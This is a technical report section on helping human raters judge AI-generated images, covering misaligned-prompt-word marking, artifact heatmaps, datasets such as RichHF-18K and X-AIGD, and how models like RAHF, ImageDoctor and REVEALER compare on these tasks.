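To tell whether reviewers checked Gemini's answers or simply deferred to them, Singla and colleagues would have needed a second group who answered the same questions without seeing those answers. If the second group found errors that the first had accepted, seeing Gemini's answers would be the likely cause. Planting some answers known to be wrong would cost less and would directly measure how many of them reviewers accept.

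## Marking the prompt words an image fails to depict

A model can highlight misaligned keywords, the prompt words that the image leaves out or gets wrong, instead of answering questions. For the mug image, the rater then sees the prompt as "three **red** mugs on a wooden shelf, a hand reaching for the **left** one".

A marked prompt takes far less reading than nine questions with nine answers, but it gives the rater less information. A mark on "left" doesn't show where the hand is. This aid can also mark only words in the prompt, so, like the question list, it can't identify the sixth finger.

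The studies below measure how well models' marks match people's judgements, mostly on generated images. They don't test whether raters judge images better when they see the marks.

### Which word is wrong?

The orange mug is an easy case, because the single word "red" names the property that is wrong. Other errors have no obvious word.

Suppose a prompt includes the words "hand," "reaching" and "left," but the image contains no hand. "Hand" is clearly misaligned, and a strict rater might also mark "reaching" and "left" because they describe what the hand should have been doing. Three marks could therefore mean three errors or one. A question list avoids this by skipping questions about things that aren't in the image, but marking prompt words has no such rule. A missing hand also has no location in the image for the rater to point to.

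When the hand reaches for the right mug instead of the left one, the words "reaching for", "left" and "one" together fail to match the image. Marking "left" seems natural because changing it to "right" would make the prompt match the image.

Counts can also be ambiguous. If the prompt asks for "three mugs" on a shelf and the image shows two mugs and a bowl, one rater might mark "three" because there are only two mugs, and another might mark "mugs" because the third object should have been one. If the prompt asked only for "mugs" and the image showed one, there would be no number to mark.

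Liang and colleagues gave their raters a rule for each kind of error.

| Error | Word to click | Where to click on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Missing person, animal or object | Its name | Nowhere |
| Wrong attribute, such as a colour | The attribute | The object |
| Wrong action | The action | The region of the action |
| Wrong number | The number | Nowhere |
| Wrong position | The word for the position | Nowhere |

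These rules resolve the case of the misplaced hand but leave unclear whether a missing hand also makes "reaching" wrong. The rule for missing objects and the rule for numbers both apply to the shelf with two mugs and a bowl.

### How RichHF-18K recorded the marks

Liang and colleagues built the RichHF-18K dataset from these judgements. It covers about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection made mostly with versions of the generator Stable Diffusion. The team kept only English prompts of 3 to 20 words. They trained 27 raters with written guidelines and examples.

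Three raters judged each image. Each rater looked at the image, read the prompt, and clicked points on the image to mark artifacts and misaligned regions. The rater then clicked the misaligned words in the prompt and gave the four scores described earlier. The project took around 3,000 hours, or a little over three minutes per judgement.

Each point stands for a disc whose radius is 1/20 of the image's height. On a square image, one disc covers about 0.8% of the area, so a rater needs several points to cover a large object. Liang and colleagues chose points because raters can place them much faster than they can draw boxes.

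The team averaged the three raters' marks on the image into a heatmap. A spot that all three marked gets three times the value of a spot that only one marked. For the words, the team took a majority vote, so a word counts as misaligned if at least two raters clicked it.

Majority voting can erase an error that every rater noticed. For example, all three raters might see that the hand is reaching for the wrong mug, but one clicks "reaching", another "left" and the third "one". Each word then has a single vote, and the combined record shows no error. The rule for positions should prevent this by having all three raters click "left", but errors that the rules don't cover could still be lost.

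### A model that rewrites the prompt

Liang and colleagues used the dataset to train a model, RAHF (Rich Automatic Human Feedback). It represents patches of the image and pieces of the prompt as vectors, joins them into one sequence, and updates each vector using all the others. The representation of "red" can therefore include information about the colour of the mugs.

Separate parts of the model use this shared representation to predict the scores, the heatmaps and the misaligned words. A text decoder marks the misaligned words by repeating the prompt and adding a suffix to each one. If the prompt is "a yellow cat" and the image shows a black cat, the correct output is "a yellow_0 cat". An interface can then remove the suffixes and highlight the words that had them. Repeating the whole prompt also makes it possible to mark a single occurrence of a repeated word. If "red" describes two objects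 and only one has the wrong colour, only that object's "red" gets the suffix.

Precision is the share of the words marked by the model that are misaligned, and recall is the share of misaligned words that the model marks.

RAHF comes in two versions. One has a separate output component for each score and heatmap, and the other takes an instruction naming the output to produce. In marking the prompt words an image fails to depict, the first reached 62.9% precision and 33.0% recall, and the second reached 61.3% and 34.1%.

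Suppose a batch of prompts contains 100 words that people consider misaligned. The second version marks 34 of them and misses the other 66. Its precision is 61.3%, so it also marks about 22 words that people consider correct, and the rater sees about 56 highlighted words in total.

A rater who checked only the highlighted words would therefore find about a third of the errors. If RAHF had an independent 0.34 chance of catching each error in the mug image, it would mark both "red" and "left" 12% of the time and neither 44% of the time.

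Some of the 22 false marks may be more reasonable than they look, because a word that only one rater marked counts as correctly depicted after the majority vote. The count also depends on how many words an error takes up. For the prompt "a fat orange cat with lasagna in its mouth, shot on Leica M6", raters marked "fat", "lasagna", "Leica" and "M6". RAHF found all but "fat", and two of the three words it found are the camera's name.

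A developer could probably raise recall by highlighting more doubtful words. The decoder assigns a probability to each word with and without the suffix, so an interface could highlight any word whose suffix has a probability above, say, 0.2. Raters would then see more false marks. Liang and colleagues report only one setting for each version, so the size of this trade-off is unknown. RAHF is a small model from 2023, and a newer one might do much better.

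### Why the misalignment heatmaps are weak

RAHF's misalignment heatmaps are less accurate still. On images where people had marked a misaligned region, the pixel-by-pixel correlation between RAHF's map and theirs was only 0.21, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. RAHF's artifact heatmaps, covered in the next section, reached 0.56.

One likely reason is that the rules require raters to click on the image only when an attribute or action is wrong. In the mug image, raters would mark the orange mug but wouldn't have to mark the hand, because the hand's error is its position. A model trained on these marks could highlight "left" in the prompt but nothing around the hand in the image.

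Raters may also disagree about where an error is. If a cat is missing from a sofa, one person might click the empty cushion, another the dog sitting there, and a third might follow the rule and click nothing. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that absent objects are ambiguous to label and suggest that this makes the misalignment marks noisier.

The maps look better on another measure, which tests whether marked spots receive higher values than the rest of the image. The best version scored 0.84, where chance is 0.5. But a map that just gave higher values to the middle of the picture, where the main subject often is, could also score above chance.

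A later model improved greatly on RAHF at scoring prompt fidelity but barely at locating errors. For *ImageDoctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM on RichHF-18K to draw boxes around suspicious regions, write out its reasoning, and then produce scores and heatmaps. Its prompt-fidelity scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores, compared with 0.47 for RAHF. For the misalignment heatmaps, the correlation was 0.225, compared with 0.212 for RAHF.

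If the three raters' marks differ widely, no model can match them closely, which would explain the small gain. Measuring how well one rater's marks predict the other two raters' marks would help test this. The part of ImageDoctor that draws the heatmaps could also be limiting the gain, since its artifact heatmaps improved only slightly too, from 0.556 to 0.571.

ImageDoctor doesn't mark prompt words, so it provides no newer figure to compare with RAHF's precision and recall. Ramos and colleagues also tested their metric on RichHF-18K, but they used the score for each whole image rather than the words people had clicked.

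### Planting errors in captions

Human marks are slow to collect. In *Mismatch Quest*, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2023) avoided much of this work by starting with correctly captioned images and having a language model, PaLM 2, introduce an error into each caption. Because the error is in the text, the software can identify exactly which words are wrong.

One image shows a glass of blue liquid. PaLM 2 changed the caption to say "red liquid" and produced three more pieces of text: an explanation ("The liquid is blue, not red"), the misaligned phrase ("red liquid"), and a label for what the image shows ("blue liquid"). Another model checked that the new caption contradicted the original and that the explanation agreed with the original. GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description, then drew a box around the blue liquid.

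This process produced about 3 million training examples, including photographs and generated images. The team inspected 300 of them by hand and found 91% to be sound.

The test set started from human descriptions of errors in SeeTRUE, an earlier collection by Yarom and colleagues. SeeTRUE contains matching and mismatching pairs of images and texts, with three descriptions of each mismatch. PaLM 2 combined the descriptions into one piece of feedback, and GroundingDINO again drew the box. Three crowd workers then judged whether the explanation, the phrase and the box were correct. Gordon and colleagues kept only the 66% of items that all three workers approved, which left 2,008.

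This makes the test answers more trustworthy but probably also makes the test easier, because the removed third of the items likely includes many of the ambiguous cases, such as missing objects. As in the review of Gemini's answers, people may also have accepted some proposals too readily.

The team then fine-tuned several VLMs on the planted errors and asked people to judge the output. For the best model, PaLI-X, people accepted the explanation 75.7% of the time, the misaligned phrase 80.1% and the box 63.5%. LLaVA-1.5, without this training, got 29.9%, 5.1% and 16.2%. On 100 images collected from papers and Reddit, PaLI-X got 71%, 80% and 60%. Like RAHF, PaLI-X was better at finding the words than the region.

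The 80% isn't comparable to RAHF's recall, because people judged only whether the phrase the model gave was correct, and a model can give one correct phrase while missing other errors. Gordon and colleagues report that their model often did this. For the mug image, it might correctly output "red mugs" but omit the hand. This may be because each altered caption used in training contained one targeted error.

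The model also drew boxes when an object was missing from the image. For example, when the text mentioned an animal that wasn't there, the model put a box around a horse. The training data may also encourage this. In one caption, PaLM 2 replaced "refrigerator" with "toaster", and the box went around the refrigerator, although nothing was wrong with it.

### Labelling elements instead of words

Some of these difficulties come from asking people to choose among words. In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4 split each prompt into elements, such as "jacket", "bow tie" and "posing", and had people label each element as matching the image or not. They say this makes labels more consistent between people. It at least keeps raters from spreading their votes across different words, because all three judge the same list of elements.

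Their dataset has about 40,000 images from 20 generators and 4,000 prompts, half of them from real users. Three people judged each image. If their overall scores differed by two points or more, the team collected another round of judgements. Raters could also flag prompts that GPT-4 had split badly.

Each element comes with a yes/no question, so marking the elements is much like answering a list of questions and displaying the answers on the prompt. The method therefore shares a weakness with question lists, because nobody labels a detail that GPT-4 leaves out.

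Han and colleagues trained a model called FGA-BLIP2 on these labels. It scores all the elements at once and matched the human labels for 76.8% of the elements. Methods that ask VLMs questions without this training matched 62 to 68%.

A program that ignores the image is a useful baseline here, as it was for PaLI's answers. The one in the table always gives the more common answer for each kind of element. Its figures are approximate because they come from the average human label.

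| What the element is about | Elements that matched the image | Always giving the commoner answer | FGA-BLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 50.7% | 50.7% | 72.8% |
| Activity | 45.2% | 54.8% | 76.3% |
| Object | 56.4% | 56.4% | 73.8% |
| Material | 66.3% | 66.3% | 80.1% |
| Shape | 43.8% | 56.2% | 67.8% |
| Count | 28.3% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Colour | 63.6% | 63.6% | 68.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude that counts are comparatively easy to check, but the high accuracy on counts is due in large part to how often generators get them wrong. A program that called every count wrong would be right about 72% of the time, and FGA-BLIP2 beats it by only 8 points. The corresponding gain is 22 points for spatial relations and less than 5 for colour.

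Newer models do better. *REVEALER* (Shi, Xiao et al., 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro matched 81.3% of the human labels on EvalMuse-40K when answering TIFA's questions. The paper's own model matched 85.3% there and 86.1% on RichHF-18K.

These figures can't be compared directly with RAHF's 34%, which is the share of misaligned words it marks, and they don't show that the problem is nearly solved. If 100 of 500 words were misaligned, RAHF would mark 34 of them and wrongly mark 22 of the other 400. It would be right about 412 words, an accuracy of 82%, while a program that marked nothing would get 80%.

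This is less of a concern on EvalMuse-40K, because roughly half the elements in most categories fail to match the image. If REVEALER is equally accurate on matching and mismatched elements, it would catch about 85 of every 100 mismatched elements and wrongly mark about 15 of every 100 matching ones. Its marks would then be far more useful to a rater than RAHF's, but a developer should measure both rates before relying on them.

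### Checking attributes one region at a time

A generator can include everything in the prompt and still connect the parts wrongly. If the prompt is "a red mug beside a blue bowl" and the image shows a blue mug beside a red bowl, "red", "mug", "blue" and "bowl" each match something in the image. Researchers call the connection between an object and its properties attribute binding. To check it, a model has to find the mug and check its colour, because a search for red anywhere in the image would also find the bowl.

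For each element of the prompt, REVEALER outputs one or more boxes around the relevant part of the image, then a written explanation, then a score from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues first trained it on examples with boxes from GroundingDINO and explanations from GPT-4o. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the format, drawing boxes that overlap the reference boxes, and giving scores close to the human labels.

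The boxes helped only after the reinforcement learning stage. Before it, adding boxes to the written explanations lowered accuracy on EvalMuse-40K from 77.9% to 72.1%. Shi and colleagues think badly placed boxes led the model to reason about the wrong thing. In the finished model, leaving out the box step lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 80.1%.

Shi and colleagues examined this with a set of images on which people had drawn the correct boxes. Overlap here means the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The researchers also counted explanations that contained hallucinations, meaning claims the image doesn't support.

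| REVEALER's box | Accuracy on the element | Explanations with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of at least 0.5 | 89.6% | 8.4% |
| Overlap below 0.5 | 76.3% | 46.2% |
| No box | 81.2% | 14.7% |

Results were worse with a wrong box than with no box. The wrong box may not have caused the errors, since an element that is hard to find may also be hard to judge.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They raised the confidence GroundingDINO needed to draw a box. The share of abstract elements without a box rose from 12.4% to 53.0%, and accuracy on abstract elements rose from 80.5% to 84.7%. Concrete elements kept nearly all their boxes, and accuracy on them rose slightly, from 86.3% to 87.2%. An aid that can leave out the box should therefore handle missing objects and abstract words better than one that always has to mark a location.

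A model can place its boxes correctly and still miss an object. Suppose an image shows three mugs, only two of them red. To check whether all the mugs are red, the model needs a box around each one. If it boxes only the two red mugs, it will leave the word "red" unmarked because every boxed mug is red.

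## Locating artifacts automatically

Question lists and marked prompts are based on the prompt, so neither can help a rater find the sixth finger in the mug image. An artifact localizer is a model that predicts from the image itself where people would see defects. An interface can lay this prediction over the image as an artifact heatmap. Most of the evidence below comes from generated images and measures how closely these heatmaps match marks that people made, not whether seeing a heatmap helps raters judge images better.

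### What counts as an artifact

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) sorts visible faults into five kinds. The study used pictures of people made by diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column shows how a prompt could request each fault.

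| Kind | What is wrong | Example | A prompt that requests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical implausibility | A body departs from realistic or common forms | A hand has six fingers | "a six-fingered hand" |
| Stylistic artifact | The image has a look typical of diffusion models, such as plastic textures | Skin shines like plastic | "a mannequin's hand" |
| Functional implausibility | An object couldn't work as intended | A mug's only handle is on the inside | "a mug with its handle inside" |
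| Violation of physics | Something defies physical law | A mug's shadow falls towards the only lamp | "a shadow pointing at the lamp" |
| Sociocultural implausibility | People appear in a way that is unlikely given a society's norms | A guest wears a swimsuit at a state banquet | "a banquet guest in a swimsuit" |

Kamali and colleagues drafted the list from research papers, guides to spotting AI images and online forums. They refined it with an experiment in which more than 50,000 people tried to tell 450 generated images from 149 photographs. The list therefore collects clues that an image is generated, and not all of these are defects. For example, shiny skin may suggest that an image is generated, but the person who asked for the image may like it.

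Surreal prompts complicate the definition further. A sixth finger is normally an artifact, even though prompts hardly ever ask for five, but it is correct if the prompt asks for "a six-fingered hand". Liang and colleagues told their raters to count distorted, missing or additional body parts as artifacts "unless specified in the text caption", and made the same exception for distorted objects, garbled text and nonsensical scenes. They didn't extend it to excessive blur, so a rater who followed the wording strictly would mark a very blurry photo as faulty even if the prompt requested one.

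The exception also applies only to what the prompt states. If the prompt asks for melting clocks in a desert and the image includes a melting table, the rater has to guess whether the user would welcome the table.

A localizer can apply the exception only if it takes the prompt as input, as RAHF and ImageDoctor do. A model given only the image would put the same patch on the sixth finger whether or not the prompt requested it. Even a localizer that uses the prompt may miss the exception, since most of the images used to train RAHF and ImageDoctor are photorealistic, and their prompts may include few requests for impossible things. Developers could test a localizer by giving it the same image with two prompts, only one of which requests the sixth finger, and checking whether the patch disappears for that prompt.

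### From people's marks to a map

To train a localizer, people mark the faults in a set of images, software converts the marks into a target map for each image, and a network learns to produce that map.

Liang and colleagues' target maps average the discs around the points that three raters clicked, so if only one rater clicks the sixth finger, the target there is 1/3. RAHF arranges its representation of the image as a grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the heatmap, and converts each value to a number between 0 and 1. Training then reduces

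loss = average over all pixels of (predicted value − target value)²

If RAHF predicts 0.5 on the finger, each pixel there adds (0.5 − 0.33)², or about 0.03, to the loss. If all three raters had clicked the finger, the target would be 1 and each pixel would add 0.25. The loss therefore penalises the same prediction more when all three raters marked the fault than when only one did.

People can also outline each fault exactly. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for X-AIGD, a dataset of realistic-looking images from 13 generators. Twelve trained annotators outlined faults in about 3,000 images and assigned each fault to one of seven types. A network can learn from such outlines by segmentation, which means deciding for every pixel whether it belongs to a fault and, if so, to which type. Fault pixels are rare, so a network could do well by labeling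 every pixel clean. To counter this, Xiao and colleagues give mistakes on rare types more weight.

Xiao and colleagues also combined people's marks differently from Liang and colleagues. Three annotators marked each image in turn, adding any faults that the others had missed, and the team kept every mark. A sixth finger that only one annotator noticed therefore has the same full-strength outline as one that all three would have marked, whereas in Liang and colleagues' data it would be faint. Xiao and colleagues wanted the marks to be complete, even where people might disagree, so a localizer can lose points for missing something that two out of three people wouldn't have marked. When other people checked a sample of the outlines, most received high confidence, though a small proportion were controversial.

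### Scoring a patch over the six-fingered hand

The usual measure for outlined faults is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels that both the model and people marked / pixels that either marked

Pixel precision and pixel recall help explain a low IoU. Precision is the share of the pixels the model marked that lie inside the outlines people drew, and recall is the share of the outlined pixels that the model marked.

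Xiao and colleagues argue that exact boundaries often don't matter and propose a looser measure that counts whole faults. A predicted patch matches a fault if the model names the right type and

pixels that both marked / pixels in the predicted patch ≥ t

where t is a threshold such as 0.5.

Suppose the mug image is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the hand covers 50,000 pixels, and the sixth finger accounts for 5,000 of those. The table compares three possible results, assuming the model names the right type. It includes the pixel-by-pixel correlation, the measure Liang and colleagues use.

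| People outlined | The model marked | IoU | Share of patch inside outline | Match at t = 0.5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sixth finger | The whole hand | 0.10 | 0.10 | No | 0.31 |
| The whole hand | The sixth finger | 0.10 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.31 |
| The whole hand | A patch as large as the hand, 60% of it on the hand | 0.43 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.58 |

The patch in the first row would probably help a rater, who would look at the hand and could count the fingers. But its IoU is only 0.10, and it also fails the looser test, which allows patches that are too small but not patches that are too large. In the second row, even a single marked pixel on the hand would count as a match. A map that scores low on either measure may therefore still be useful to a rater, and a rater may not notice the mark in a map that counts as a match.

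The table also shows that a correlation can't stand in for an IoU, since the same patch has a correlation of 0.31 and an IoU of 0.10.

### How five localizers compare

The table includes three localizers not mentioned earlier in this report. Zhang, Xu and colleagues released PAL4VST in 2023, Kang, Wen and colleagues released LEGION in 2025, and Xiao and colleagues trained a segmentation network on X-AIGD.

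| Localizer | Training data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL4VST (2023) | 10,168 images from 11 generators, with outlines | Segmentation network | Relatively low agreement with people in a 2026 test |
| RAHF (2023) | About 16,000 images, with points | Joint model of image and prompt | Correlation of 0.556 with people's maps |
| LEGION (2025) | 12,236 images, with outlines | VLM that draws masks and writes explanations | IoU of 9.1% on X-AIGD |
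| ImageDoctor (2025) | The same images as RAHF | VLM that reasons first, with a separate heatmap decoder | Correlation of 0.571 with people's maps |
| X-AIGD segmenter (2026) | Up to 1,000 images from five generators, with outlines | Segmentation network | IoU of 27.2% on X-AIGD |

RAHF and ImageDoctor can be compared directly because they share training data and a test set. The table of example patches gives a rough sense of what their scores mean. A correlation of 0.56 is about what a patch of the right size would get if a little under 60% of it fell on the fault, although real maps usually have several patches of varying brightness.

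Using the prompt seems to account for little of that score. Liang and colleagues also trained ResNet-50, an older image network that doesn't take the prompt as input, and it reached 0.506. The version of RAHF with a separate output component for each heatmap did worse, at 0.425. Most visible faults in these images can evidently be found from the picture alone.

ImageDoctor is much more elaborate, but its additions raised the correlation by only 0.015. After the VLM draws its boxes and writes its reasoning, it produces a special token that triggers an artifact map. A decoder combines this token with the image features to draw the map. To create the reasoning for training, Guo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain people's scores for images in which the faults people had marked were already circled. Further training rewarded ImageDoctor for boxes that cover the marked areas, exclude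 clean areas and don't overlap.

The two X-AIGD results are harder to compare. Xiao and colleagues' segmenter had a pixel precision of 40.4% and a recall of 45.4%, against 29.1% and 11.7% for LEGION. But the segmenter was trained on annotations from the same project that supplied the test outlines, and on images from five of the 13 generators in the test. LEGION was trained on another team's annotations, which followed different conventions. The result shows that LEGION transfers poorly to this dataset, but not that segmentation is the better method.

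Xiao and colleagues tested whether seven existing detectors, built to tell generated images from photographs, could also locate artifacts. They compared the regions that influenced each detector's decision with people's outlines of the artifacts. The most accurate detector was right on 82.5% of images, averaged over real and generated ones, but its regions had an IoU of only 9.0% with the outlines. Five of the others had IoUs below 3%. The detectors weren't consistently better on images with visible artifacts than on images without them, so they probably rely mostly on traces that people can't see. Highlighting those traces would direct raters to places where they could find nothing wrong.

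### Which faults the segmenter finds

Scores differ widely between kinds of fault, which overall scores don't show. In X-AIGD, the "semantics" category covers errors in the structure of things, so it probably includes a sixth finger on a hand, while the "symbols" category includes distorted lettering.

| Type of fault | Share of annotated faults | Pixel precision | Pixel recall |
|---|---|---|---|
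| Edges and shapes | 56.5% | 32.8% | 50.1% |
| Semantics | 17.2% | 19.9% | 23.5% |
| Symbols | 10.9% | 43.8% | 54.2% |
| Textures | 9.6% | 17.7% | 9.1% |
| Commonsense | 2.5% | 11.3% | 2.2% |
| Colour | 1.6% | 10.9% | 2.5% |
| Physics | 1.6% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The segmenter finds almost none of the area that annotators marked for physics violations, such as incorrect reflections. Some of these figures may be low because the segmenter also has to name the type of artifact, and it found the right area but gave it the wrong label. A rater doesn't need the type, so the segmenter could be somewhat more useful than the table implies.

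The segmenter probably fails on physics errors partly because it had few to learn from. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because faulty symbols are less common than semantic faults and the segmenter finds them more than twice as well. A warped letter looks wrong on its own, but to recognise a wrong reflection, the segmenter has to compare it with the object it should match.

Xiao and colleagues found that their models also have trouble with structural faults. The models associate certain things, such as horses, with errors and struggle to tell a correct one from a faulty one. One version of the segmenter also learned to detect generated images. It correctly marked distorted letters in one example but wrongly flagged legible text in another. It also struggled with spelling mistakes, which can't be detected without knowing the word.

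Hands are likely to cause the same confusion. Liang and colleagues noticed that their raters marked faces and hands more than necessary, partly because people naturally look there. They repeatedly asked the raters to be less fussy, and they consider the remaining excess minor. Even without that excess, a model could earn a good score by marking most hands, since generators often draw hands badly. A bright patch on the mug image might then mean only that the image contains a hand. A developer could check this by running the localizer on pairs of similar images, one with a normal hand and one with a six-fingered hand, and comparing the brightness of the patches.

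### False alarms on clean images

Artifact localizers have been trained on few clean images. Liang and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the images in the collection they drew on were free of artifacts. In their test set, 69 of 995 images had no artifact marks.

On those 69 images the correct map is blank, so any error comes from false marks. The average squared error was 0.00095 for RAHF and 0.00076 for ImageDoctor. A single mistaken click by one of three raters, which adds one disc at a third of full strength, would produce an error of about 0.00087 on a square image. The false marks are therefore small on average, but the average doesn't show whether they are faint marks on every image, which a rater could ignore, or bright patches on a few.

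When Xiao and colleagues tested LEGION, it produced a mask and at least one description of a fault for every image, including real photographs. They attribute this to its training, which used only generated images. LEGION's descriptions also sometimes mentioned things that weren't in the image, such as hands.

The harm from false alarms depends heavily on how many images are faulty. For example, a rater might go through a batch of 1,000 images with a localizer that marks 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the clean ones.

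| Faulty images in the batch | Faulty images marked | Clean images marked | Share of marked images that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 720 | 30 | 4% |
| 100 | 80 | 270 | 77% |

At ten seconds per false alarm, the second batch wastes 45 minutes instead of five. Losing raters' trust may matter more than the lost time. A rater who finds nothing behind three out of four marks has good reason to stop checking them, and would then get no help finding the 80 real faults. Some raters might instead trust the marks too much and lower the score of a clean image because it has one.

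A developer can reduce false alarms by showing only the brightest parts of a map. The sensible way to set the cut-off is to run the localizer on images that people have carefully checked and found clean, and choose a level at which few of them are marked. A higher cut-off also lowers recall, so the developer needs to measure both recall and false alarms.

### What happens with newer generators

A localizer's training images come only from generators that existed when people marked the artifacts in them. Eldesokey and colleagues used PAL4VST in the automatic version of their evaluation because VLMs can't mark faults by painting over them. PAL4VST's agreement with human raters was relatively low. They think this is likely because it was trained on images from earlier diffusion models and needs to be adapted to newer ones.

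That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing PAL4VST on old and new images or by retraining it. Even if PAL4VST worked as well as it ever had, agreement could be low because the faulty areas differed so little in size. In their main evaluation of four recent generators, an image's artifact score was based on how much of it raters painted over, with 1 meaning none. The averages ranged from 0.995 to 0.998, so raters painted over only 0.2 to 0.5% of an image on average. A localizer that misjudges the faulty area by 1% of the image would rank such images almost at random.

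These scores show that the faulty areas are small, but faults could still be common or important. In the worked example above, the sixth finger covers 0.5% of the image, so a generator that put an extra finger of that size in every picture, with no other faults, would score 0.995. Eldesokey and colleagues read the scores more favorably, as a sign that recent generators have largely closed the gap in suppressing low-level artifacts.

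X-AIGD gives some reason to doubt that faults had become much rarer by 2024. Dividing the number of marked faults by the images chosen for annotation gives about 4.4 per image for Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and about 4.9 for FLUX.1-dev and 4.8 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, both from 2024. All three generators had instructions to avoid "bad hands" and "extra digit", among other things. The comparison is rough, because annotators discarded low-quality images, possibly more of them from the older generator, and because a slightly bent edge counts as much as a missing arm. It also doesn't cover generators released since.

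A localizer can work on images from a generator it wasn't trained on. Liang and colleagues show examples in which RAHF, trained mostly on images from versions of Stable Diffusion, locates faults in images from Muse, a generator with a different design. These are selected examples, so they show that transfer is possible but not how reliable it is. X-AIGD could provide better evidence, since its segmenter was trained on images from five generators and tested on images from those five and eight others. However, the overall scores pool all 13, so they don't show whether the segmenter does worse on the unfamiliar ones.

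Before giving raters artifact maps for a new generator's images, a developer should have people mark artifacts in a few hundred images without seeing the localizer's output, then compare their marks with that output. Half of the images should come from the new generator and half from an older one, and the same people should mark both sets. If the localizer does much worse on the new images, its training data is probably out of date. If it does badly on both sets, the problem is more likely to be the localizer model or how people mark faults.

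### Learning from rarer and subtler faults

Faulty examples take longer to collect as faults become rarer. Liang and colleagues' project took roughly ten minutes per image across three raters. At that pace, collecting 900 faulty images would take about 170 hours if 90% of images were faulty and 1,500 hours if 10% were. The extra clean images would still be useful, because a localizer needs thousands of normal hands to learn that a hand alone isn't a fault.

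Xiao and colleagues suggest two cheaper sources of examples. One is to have people correct the marks that an existing localizer produces. This works best for the kinds of fault the localizer already finds. For physics errors, people would have to add nearly every mark themselves, and they may be less inclined to search an image that already appears checked.

Developers can also plant faults by editing images automatically, using the edited area as a rough mark of where the fault is. Software could add a finger to thousands of normal hands. But a localizer might learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the extra finger, and planted faults may differ from those generators make. Developers would still need some unplanted faults from generated images to test the localizer on.

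Shrinking an image can also erase small faults before the model processes it. Guo and colleagues shrank their training images to 512 by 512 pixels. If the original is 1,024 pixels wide, a finger 40 pixels across shrinks to 20, which is probably enough to count it. Text 8 pixels high shrinks to 4, which may make a spelling mistake impossible to see. Processing the image in overlapping sections at full resolution would keep such details, but a model that processes one section at a time can't compare a mug in one section with its reflection in another.

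Some subtle faults have no single correct location. If a mug's shadow falls towards the lamp, one annotator might outline the shadow, another the lamp and a third both. All of them have noticed the same error, but a localizer trained on their marks gets contradictory targets. For these faults, a sentence such as "the shadow points the wrong way" would be easier to learn and to check than a marked region. Developers could ask a general-purpose VLM to write such a sentence. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) tests how well these models detect and locate conspicuous defects.

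Finally, a localizer learns to treat unmarked areas as clean, even where annotators missed a fault. Kamali and colleagues found that viewing time affected how accurately people could tell whether an image was real, so annotators in a hurry probably miss subtle faults too. Xiao and colleagues' three rounds of marking reduce this problem, because the second and third annotators look for what the others missed. If annotators spend no more time on each training image than the raters who will use the map spend on theirs, the localizer will tend to miss the same faults as those raters.

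## What a heatmap does and does not tell a rater

The meaning of a bright patch over the hand in the mug image depends on the type of heatmap. On a prediction map, which an artifact localizer produces, it means that the model predicts people will mark a defect there. On an attribution map, it means that this part of the image influenced another model's output, such as a classification of the image as AI-generated, and that output may have nothing to do with the sixth finger.

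The two maps can look identical, and researchers sometimes treat them as the same thing. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) provides a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to its detector's verdict and describes this as "localization of AI-generated artifacts". The map locates whatever the detector responds to, but a rater would probably take "artifacts" to mean visible faults.

Most of the evidence below comes from studies in which people or models classified images or tried to detect AI-generated ones. None of these studies gave heatmaps to raters scoring artifacts.

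### How the maps are made

A prediction map comes from a model trained on people's marks. If the model was trained on Liang and colleagues' data, a value of 0.33 on the sixth finger means the model predicts that about one rater in three will mark that finger.

An attribution map needs no marks. Software calculates how much each part of an image contributed to the score that an existing model gave the whole image. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) applied three common attribution methods to models that predict how authentic an image looks to people, in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*.

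The simplest method is masking. The software blanks out a square patch around a pixel, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. Re Depaolini and Hasson did this with patches 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide:

importance of a pixel = average over patch sizes of (score of the full image − score with the patch blanked out)

Suppose a detector gives the mug image a score of 0.90 for "AI-generated", and that separately blanking out three patches of different sizes centred on the sixth finger gives 0.90, 0.84 and 0.66. The drops are 0, 0.06 and 0.24, so the finger's importance is their average, 0.10. In an image 224 pixels wide, the largest patch covers about 8% of the area, which is more than the whole hand in the earlier worked example, so some of the finger's brightness on the heatmap would belong to its surroundings.

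LIME, the second method, divides the image into regions of similar colour and texture. It makes many copies of the image (1,200 in this study), blanks out random regions in each, and fits a linear formula that predicts a copy's score from which regions remain. The heatmap shows each region's weight in the formula as brightness. The map is only as accurate as the formula, which on average explained no more than about 60% of the variation in any model's scores.

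The third method, Grad-CAM, uses the model's internal features instead of masking. It weights each feature by how strongly a small change in it would affect the score, adds the weighted features together and enlarges the result. The features come from a coarse grid, so the patches on the final map have soft edges.

### What bright and dark areas mean

| Area | Prediction map | Attribution map |
|---|---|---|
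| Bright | People would probably mark something here | This area pushed the score towards the verdict |
| Dark | The model doesn't expect people to mark anything here | The method found little influence here, or found that the area pushed the score the other way |

A bright area on a prediction map is a good reason to look for a fault, but one on an attribution map may mark something that influenced the model and that nobody can see. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for fake photos in online shop reviews. Its detection score fell from 0.9999 (1 is perfect) to 0.7254 when they converted the fake images to the file format of the real ones. The detector had mostly learned to recognise file formats, so an accurate attribution map for it would highlight compression traces rather than defects.

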